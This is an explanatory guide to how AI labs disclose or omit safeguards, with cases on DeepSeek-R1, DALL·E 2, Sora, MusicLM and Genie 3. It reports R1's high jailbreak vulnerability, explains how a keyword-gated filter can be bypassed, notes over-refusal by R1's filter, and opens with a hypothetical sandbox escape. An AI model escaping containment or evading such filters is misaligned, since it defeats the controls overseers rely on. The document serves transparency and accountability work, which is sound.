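These options work best together. If a model escapes from its sandbox through an unpatched flaw, the lab could immediately tell the affected companies and the regulator, publicly report the escape with the method redacted, and promise to describe the method by a specific date.

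### The redaction rules in California and the EU

California's SB 53 lets a developer redact the documents it must publish, including its transparency report, when necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. The developer must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those reasons allow. It must also keep the unredacted information for five years.

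The list of reasons for withholding doesn't include embarrassment or unfinished results. Privacy isn't listed separately, though a developer could rely on it where a privacy law forbids publication. A company can get around the rule on reasons by claiming that even a description of the gap would be dangerous. Keeping the original for five years makes this claim riskier, because investigators may later be able to compare the two versions.

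Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a company gives the AI Office its full model report, redacted only where national security laws require it. If the company has to publish a summary, it may leave out material that would make its safeguards less effective or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. The code does not require the company to mark what it left out or explain why.

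The EU's regulator therefore sees more than California's, but California's rule makes it easier for readers to tell that something is missing. Neither rule normally covers a paper about an unreleased model, because the lab publishes it voluntarily. The lab can leave out anything without marking the gap, provided the result isn't misleading in a way that other laws prohibit. A careful lab would follow California's practice anyway, since marking a gap takes only one line.

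### A voice model's filter in three versions

Suppose a lab announces a model that can imitate a person's voice from a short recording. Its full description of the misuse filter might look like this:

> When someone uploads a recording, a filter compares the voice with those of the 3,000 public figures listed in the appendix. It rejects the recording if the similarity score is 0.82 or higher. We tested the October version with 1,000 recordings of people on the list. It missed 4 of 500 ordinary recordings and 56 of 500 to which we had added background music. The filter does not protect people who are not on the list. Only 25 employees can use the model.

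The redacted version keeps nearly all of this:

> When someone uploads a recording, a filter compares the voice with those of 3,000 public figures [names removed because the list would show who is unprotected]. It refuses the recording if the voice is too similar to one of theirs [threshold removed because it could help people evade the filter]. The filter does not protect anyone else. We tested the October version with 1,000 recordings of people on the list. It missed 4 of 500 ordinary recordings and 56 of 500 that we had altered [method removed until we fix this weakness; we will publish it or explain the delay by 1 March]. Only 25 employees can use the model.

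The lab has removed three details and given a reason for each. Readers still learn that the filter misses 11.2% of altered recordings, compared with 0.8% of ordinary ones. People could ask the lab privately whether they are on the list.

The misleading version is shorter:

> A filter checks uploaded recordings for the voices of public figures. In our tests, it stopped more than 99% of ordinary attempts to imitate them. We are withholding further details for safety reasons.

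Every sentence could be true, since the filter did stop 496 of 500 ordinary recordings, or 99.2%. But the lab left out the altered recordings, which lower the overall rate to 94%. Safety is no reason to withhold the rate for altered recordings, because it wouldn't help an attacker without details of how the lab altered them.

The missing sentence about everyone else matters even more, because a fraudster who wants money from parents will imitate their son or daughter, and the filter wouldn't stop this. The lab can't plausibly call this limitation a secret either, since anyone with access could discover it by uploading a recording of a friend.

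## Checking a paper against the lab's other documents

The lab's misleading description of the voice filter left out the altered recordings, and a reader could discover this only by comparing it with a second document that gave the full test results. Reviewers, journalists and regulators can make such comparisons systematically, even without access to the model.

### How to compare the documents

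The first step is to collect everything the lab has published about the model, including the paper and its appendices, any earlier versions, the announcement, the project page, model or system cards, and the download page. Outside tests and any referees' reports published by a journal belong in the collection too. Some useful documents are in less obvious places. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, for example, draws on the supplement to a scientific paper and on a disclosure from DeepSeek's policy pages.

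The next step is to write down each document's date and the version of the model it describes, and to save a copy, because a lab can change a web page without telling anyone. If a paper gives only the model's name, the record should list the version as unknown.

The next step is to make a table with a row for every safeguard and known failure, a column for every document, and the exact wording in each cell. A paraphrase can easily turn "will block" into "blocks", and statements that seem to contradict each other may cover different things. For example, Stanford CRFM quotes DeepSeek as writing that it gets licensed data from outside providers, and also that it trained one of its base models exclusively on plain web pages and e-books. Both could be true if the first statement is about other models, or if DeepSeek had licences for some of the e-books, so the table should record this as a question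 for DeepSeek.

Finally, classify each difference:

| Difference | How to recognise it | What to ask the lab |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard is missing from the paper | Another document from the same time describes it | Did the model in the paper have it? |
| The paper describes a safeguard that the tested model lacked | The methods section or another document shows that the experiments ran without it | What are the results with it on? |
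| The paper presents a planned safeguard as working | Another document gives a later starting date or uses the future tense | When did it start working, and for whom? |
| The paper leaves out a failure | Another document shows that the lab already knew about it | Who knew, and did the paper's authors? |
| Something changed after publication | Each document was accurate on its own date | Does the old document direct readers to the new one? |

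A failure that the lab discovered only after publishing its paper isn't an omission, though the lab may still owe readers an update. Some differences fit two rows of the table. Some make the model look more dangerous than it is, so the table should also include omitted safeguards that would have made the lab look better.

How people can use the finished table depends on their job. A regulator may be able to demand internal test results, while a journalist has to ask for them. A journal referee can recommend against publication until the authors answer. Reviewers of anonymous conference submissions may have to leave the comparison to others.

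### DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 is a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It is a good example because the company published the research twice. DeepSeek posted a preprint in January 2025 and let anyone download the weights. On 17 September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a long supplement. The model was public between the two publications, and by September people had downloaded it 10.9 million times from Hugging Face, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

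DeepSeek's January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gave scores on 20 benchmarks, none of which tested safety. It discussed safety mainly in describing a final round of reinforcement learning and in explaining a low test score. The final round rewarded R1 partly for harmlessness, judging its reasoning as well as its answers. The low score was on a quiz of facts in Chinese, where R1 got 63.7% and DeepSeek's earlier V3 model got 68.0%. DeepSeek said that R1 refused some of the questions after "safety RL" and could have scored over 70% without it. This loss of accuracy was the only effect of the safety training that the preprint quantified.

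Scientific American reports that DeepSeek added details about R1's training data and safety in response to the referees' comments. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said that if companies don't share much of this process publicly, it becomes very hard to evaluate whether such systems pose risks. The exchange with the referees is also worth checking for other claims. DeepSeek denied there that R1 had learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model had taken in AI-generated text from the web.

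The *Nature* article, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), has a short statement on ethics and safety that refers readers to the supplement for results. The supplement describes a safeguard that the DeepSeek-AI team hadn't mentioned in January, a filter on the company's own service. Software first compares each user's query with a list of keywords. If there is a match, DeepSeek sends the conversation to V3 with instructions to check it against 11 safety standards, and the system then decides whether to retract it. DeepSeek published the instructions in full but not the keywords, which matter because a harmful request that contains none of them never reaches V3.

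Anyone who downloads R1 gets the model without this filter. DeepSeek recommends that developers build a similar one. It reported results with and without its own filter. The GPT-4o figures are for the May 2024 version.

| Test | R1 without the filter | R1 with the filter | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on six public safety benchmarks (higher is safer) | 85.9% | 95.0% | 92.2% |
| Score on HarmBench, one of the six | 35.0% | 89.3% | 72.7% |
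| Unsafe answers to DeepSeek's own 1,120 questions | 25.2% | 8.5% | 22.0% |
| Refusals of the same questions | 5.6% | 27.3% | 17.1% |
| Unsafe answers when jailbreaks were added | 85.9% | 4.3% | 30.4% |
| Refusals when jailbreaks were added | 1.9% | 87.3% | 57.3% |
| Safety score across 50 languages | 74.2% | 85.9% | 75.2% |

The figure 85.9% appears three times in this table and means something different each time, so anyone who quotes it has to name the test and the version.

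People who had downloaded R1 most needed the jailbreak result. When DeepSeek added instructions from a collection of 2,232 jailbreaks to its test questions, the unfiltered R1 gave unsafe answers 85.9% of the time. V3, built on the same base model, did so 36.4% of the time. Something in R1's later training probably made it easier to manipulate, though DeepSeek didn't test what.

The filter brought the rate down to 4.3%, mostly through refusals. Refusing is fine for jailbreaks, but the filter also made the service refuse 27.3% of the ordinary test questions, many of which DeepSeek would have preferred it to answer with a warning. The score for 50 languages only partly reflects this drawback, because DeepSeek gave five points for a safe answer, four for a refusal and none for an unsafe answer. A system that refused everything would score 80%, which is more than R1 scored without the filter.

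The HarmBench score may be less alarming than it looks. DeepSeek attributes it to questions about intellectual property, such as requests for song lyrics, though it didn't break the score down by topic. Hiding R1's reasoning raised the score from 35.0% to 58.0%, which suggests some of the unsafe material was in the reasoning. The average without the filter is a partial measurement, because DeepSeek gave separate figures with and without the filter only for HarmBench and used the same five other scores in both averages.

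DeepSeek's own commentary sometimes omits the test conditions. It says that R1 "performs exceptionally well" on questions about illegal and criminal behaviour. This is true of the filtered service, which gave unsafe answers to 6.6% of those questions. Without the filter, the rate was 28.9%, the highest of any model in the comparison. Someone who downloaded the model, which comes without the filter, would badly misjudge its safety from that sentence alone.

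Comparisons with other companies' models also need care, because those models' results include the effects of any filters those companies use. Comparing R1 without its filter to GPT-4o therefore puts R1 at a disadvantage if the question is which model was trained better. But that comparison is the relevant one for a developer choosing between downloading R1 and paying for access to GPT-4o.

DeepSeek also concluded that open-source models have worse problems with jailbreaks than closed ones, and Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) reported this as one of the main findings. The figures support this conclusion for R1, but not well for Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an open model that gave unsafe answers to 29.7% of the jailbreak prompts, slightly fewer than GPT-4o.

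In the comparison table, the two versions look like this:

| Item | January preprint | September supplement | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on DeepSeek's own service | Absent | Described and tested | Safeguard missing from the paper, if it was running in January |
| R1's weakness against jailbreaks | Absent | Reported | Failure left out, if DeepSeek knew about it in January; otherwise a later finding |
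| Training for harmlessness | Described without results | Tests of the trained model | Results added later |
| Safety of the smaller "distilled" models | Absent | Absent from the safety report | Missing from both |

The last row covers six smaller models that DeepSeek made and released. It trained versions of Qwen and Meta's Llama on about 800,000 samples collected during R1's development. DeepSeek explained in the preprint that these models had no reinforcement learning stage, so they didn't go through the round that rewarded R1 for harmlessness. Some of the samples may have taught them to refuse harmful requests, and some of the models may have kept safety training from their original developers, though further training can weaken it. But all six have "R1" in their names, so a reader could easily assume that R1's safety training and test results apply to them.

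A developer who read only the preprint before downloading the weights might believe that the harmlessness training was enough protection. A user of DeepSeek's app who read only the preprint might make the opposite mistake and think that this training was the only protection, when the app may already have had a filter. A link to a safety report would not have prevented either mistake in January, because DeepSeek had not published one. From September, a link would have helped with both.

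It is unclear how much DeepSeek knew about R1's safety when it posted the preprint in January. It took four of its six benchmark scores from a Stanford leaderboard in April 2025 and compared R1 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February, so it can't have had these comparisons ready in January. It may have had earlier results, since it built its own set of questions to monitor R1's safety, but it gives no dates for those tests or for the filter.

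DeepSeek may also have run tests that appear in neither version. South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’* (2025) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the company had evaluated such risks internally, and adds that Chinese companies don't announce the details. Because this comes from a single unnamed source, it is reason enough to ask DeepSeek about the tests, but not to list them under failures left out. The safety report in the supplement measures whether R1 answers harmful questions, not how much it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network.

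Outside tests had filled part of the gap long before September. In February, Zhang, Lei and colleagues warned of significant safety deficiencies in DeepSeek's models in *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025). They cited an earlier test by Cisco's Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania in which every attack on R1 succeeded. A journalist who compared only DeepSeek's own documents would have missed both findings.

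*Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a critique on Springer Nature's community site, objects that the safety evaluations were still limited after peer review and calls for independent audits. That seems reasonable, since DeepSeek ran most of the tests and wrote many of the questions. But DeepSeek's supplement was far more useful than the preprint, and critics can now object to particular numbers.

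### Image, video and music generators

OpenAI announced its image generator DALL·E 2 in April 2022 with a paper and a separate system card. In the paper, *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh and colleagues briefly discussed risks such as convincing fakes and referred readers to the card for more, so anyone reading about the risks on the day of the announcement could see where to find the details.

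An appendix to the paper explains that OpenAI had trained a separate production version of the model on a larger dataset filtered for safety. The paper's experiments used other versions. Someone who read the main text and the system card, but not the appendix, would wrongly attribute the results to the filtered model. A sentence beside the results identifying the versions used would prevent this mistake, but the link to the card would not. OpenAI had created the same risk a few months earlier with GLIDE.

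A reader who skipped the card would also miss a risk that OpenAI saw in announcing the model at all. A 2022 press article in the AI Incident Database quotes the card's warning that showing what the technology could do "could motivate various actors to increase their investment in related technologies". This concern applies to any research-stage release, even if no one outside the lab gets access.

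OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022), dated 18 May, reported that users had made more than three million images, that the company had improved its text filters, and that it would admit up to 1,000 new people a week. The April documents were therefore out of date on the strength of the filters and the number of users. The product page, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, describes further protections, including techniques to prevent photorealistic pictures of real people's faces and monitoring by both software and staff.

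OpenAI divided the information differently when it announced its video generator Sora on 15 February 2024. The technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators*, covered the general method, the model's abilities and some visual mistakes, such as glass that doesn't shatter properly. Of the two, only the product page had a safety section. It described testing by outside experts on misinformation, hateful content and bias, and a classifier in development that would recognise Sora's videos. It also described prompt filters for a future product, and labels that OpenAI would add to the video files if it released one.

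Someone who read only the technical report might have concluded, wrongly and unfairly, that OpenAI had done no safety work on Sora. The report linked to the product page for a longer list of the model's visual mistakes, so a reader interested in safety had little reason to follow the link. A link that mentioned safety would probably have prevented the misunderstanding.

The product page could lead to the opposite mistake, because most of the protections it described were for a product that didn't exist yet. OpenAI generally made this clear by using the future tense, but a journalist who summarised the page as "Sora rejects harmful prompts" would have presented a plan as a working safeguard. OpenAI published a system card when it released Sora to the public in December 2024.

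Google's paper on MusicLM, a model that generates music from written descriptions, was accurate when it was published in January 2023 but out of date by the spring. The researchers had tested whether the model copied its training data and found an approximate match for about 1% of examples. They stressed that the risks needed more work and wrote that they had no plans to release the model. On 10 May, Google let the public sign up to try MusicLM in AI Test Kitchen, its app for experimental models. The company blocked some requests that named particular artists or asked for vocals.

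Anyone who read the January paper that summer would have wrongly believed that the public had no access, and would not have known about the new restrictions. A link could have corrected this only if someone had added it after 10 May. The researchers' 1% figure is also for the January model, and applies to the public version only if Google kept the same weights.

Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced on 5 August 2025, is a more recent case. It is a world model, which generates an environment continuously as a user moves through it. Google DeepMind offered a preview to a small group of academics and creators. In its announcement, it acknowledged that real-time, open-ended generation raised new safety problems and said it had worked with its responsible development team. But it didn't name the safeguards in the preview or give any test results.

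Readers therefore learned that somebody had thought about safety, but not what they had done. They might reasonably have inferred that a filter existed, but they couldn't tell from the announcement what it blocked. In January 2026, Google made Project Genie, an experimental product based on Genie 3, available to adults in the United States who subscribed to its most expensive AI plan. Anyone still relying on the August announcement would have thought that only a few selected people could use the model. A link to the new product would have corrected that, but readers would still have needed a page describing the original safeguards.

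### Whether a paper has to repeat the system card

Labs can sensibly defend leaving safeguards out of a paper on the grounds that the system card already covers them. The two documents have different readers, conference papers have page limits, and a single description is easier to keep current than several copies. OpenAI changed DALL·E 2's filters within six weeks, so a full description in the paper would have been wrong for most of the paper's life.

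A lab can defend omissions from a paper by pointing to the model's system card if the card exists when the paper appears, covers the same version of the model, and is easy to find from the paper. DALL·E 2 nearly met these conditions. Sora had no system card for almost ten months after it was announced, though its product page gave some of the same information. DeepSeek couldn't have used this defence for R1 in January 2025.

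A link to another document isn't always enough, however. If the experiments used a different model from the one in the system card, the paper has to say so, or the card will mislead people who read both. The paper also has to say when most users won't have a safeguard. In January, DeepSeek could have written that "the downloadable model does not include the filter on our own service", assuming the filter was running by then. That sentence needs no extra page and won't soon go out of date.

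### What a difference proves

Comparing a lab's documents can show that one omits a fact found in another, but it rarely shows why. The scientists may not have known about an incident that the security staff were investigating, a different team may have written the card, or an editor may have cut a paragraph for length. With OpenAI's unit-distance model, for example, the public record doesn't establish what the announcement's writers knew.

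Stronger evidence of intent would be a draft containing an unfavourable result that the published version lacks, or a message asking somebody to remove it. A pattern can also be evidence, because if a lab repeatedly reports the tests its models pass and omits the ones they fail, the omissions are hard to explain as coincidence. Regulators and courts can sometimes get the drafts. Other people usually have only the dates, and should write "DeepSeek did not mention the filter" rather than "DeepSeek hid the filter".

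A reviewer doesn't need to prove intent before asking for a correction. Asking without an accusation also makes it easier for the lab to agree.

There is much less evidence on whether readers are misled. Surveys of model cards and papers count what is missing, but they don't measure what readers believe. The 10.9 million downloads of R1 don't show whether people were misled either, since some of those who downloaded it may have known it was easy to jailbreak.

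Medicine has better evidence. In a 2014 trial by Boutron and colleagues, 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer study that had failed to show a clear benefit. Some read a version that emphasised favourable findings, and others read one that the researchers had rewritten more neutrally. Those who read the favourable version rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a ten-point scale. So selective presentation can mislead even professionals, though the effect was modest. This may not apply to a paper about a theorem or a video generator that has no safety section, because its readers may draw no conclusion about safety.

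Somebody could cheaply test whether the omission misleads readers. They could give one group of developers the January preprint on R1 and another group the same preprint with a paragraph about the filter, then ask both how often the downloaded model would answer a harmful question. Until someone does, writers should say only that such an omission could mislead readers.

### Correcting the record

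A lab that finds a gap in an old paper has to tell both future readers and people who have already acted on the paper. It can inform future readers by posting a new version. Preprint servers keep every version with its date, so the lab can add a safety section without erasing what it originally wrote. DeepSeek did this with R1 in January 2026, posting a much longer version in the same place a year after the first preprint. Anyone who cites "the R1 preprint" now needs to give the version or date, because only the later version has a safety report.

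The new version should begin with a short note on what changed, or readers will have to compare the two texts line by line. For R1, a note in September 2025 could have read:

> We added this note on 17 September 2025. The first version of this paper reported no safety tests. We now report safety tests in section 4.3 of the supplement to the *Nature* article. The downloadable model does not include the filter we use on our own service. Without that filter, it gave unsafe answers to 85.9% of test questions with jailbreaks added. These tests do not cover the six distilled models.

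The note gives the worst figure and lists the models it leaves out. A note that read only "safety evaluation added" would be accurate, but it would give developers already using R1 no reason to open the supplement.

A paper and the lab's related documents should link to each other. A system card normally links back to the paper, because labs write it at the same time or later. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for instance, links to the paper, system card and product page for DALL·E 2. The older paper tends to lack a link forward, because someone has to go back and add it. A single line at the top of the January MusicLM paper would have been enough: "Since 10 May 2023, the public has been able to apply to use a version of this model."

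A link may also lead to a later version of a document than the reader needs. OpenAI keeps the DALL·E 2 system card on GitHub, and the address in the DALL·E 3 card leads to whatever text is current there. This suits a customer who wants to know about today's safeguards, but a reviewer who wants the wording from April 2022 has to look through the file's history. A careful lab would link to both the original and current versions and label them.

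People who have already downloaded a model probably won't reread the paper, so for an open model the download page is the most important place to post the correction. A lab can also write to companies with paid access. If a journal has published the paper and the omission affects a conclusion, the lab should ask the editors for a formal correction. For a safeguard that the lab added later, a dated note on the project page is enough.

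Web pages and blog posts need the same treatment, even though labs can change them without notice. The lab should leave the old sentence visible or quote it in the note. Otherwise, anyone who criticised the original wording will seem to have invented it.

Critics also have to correct their comparisons, as FAR.AI's outdated entry on OpenAI's o3 shows. The best way to avoid such mistakes is to send the lab the table before publishing and allow a few days for a reply, unless people are in danger in the meantime. The published comparison should give the date of the last check and the version of every document. If the lab then fixes a gap, the critic can mark that row as corrected and leave the original entry in place.
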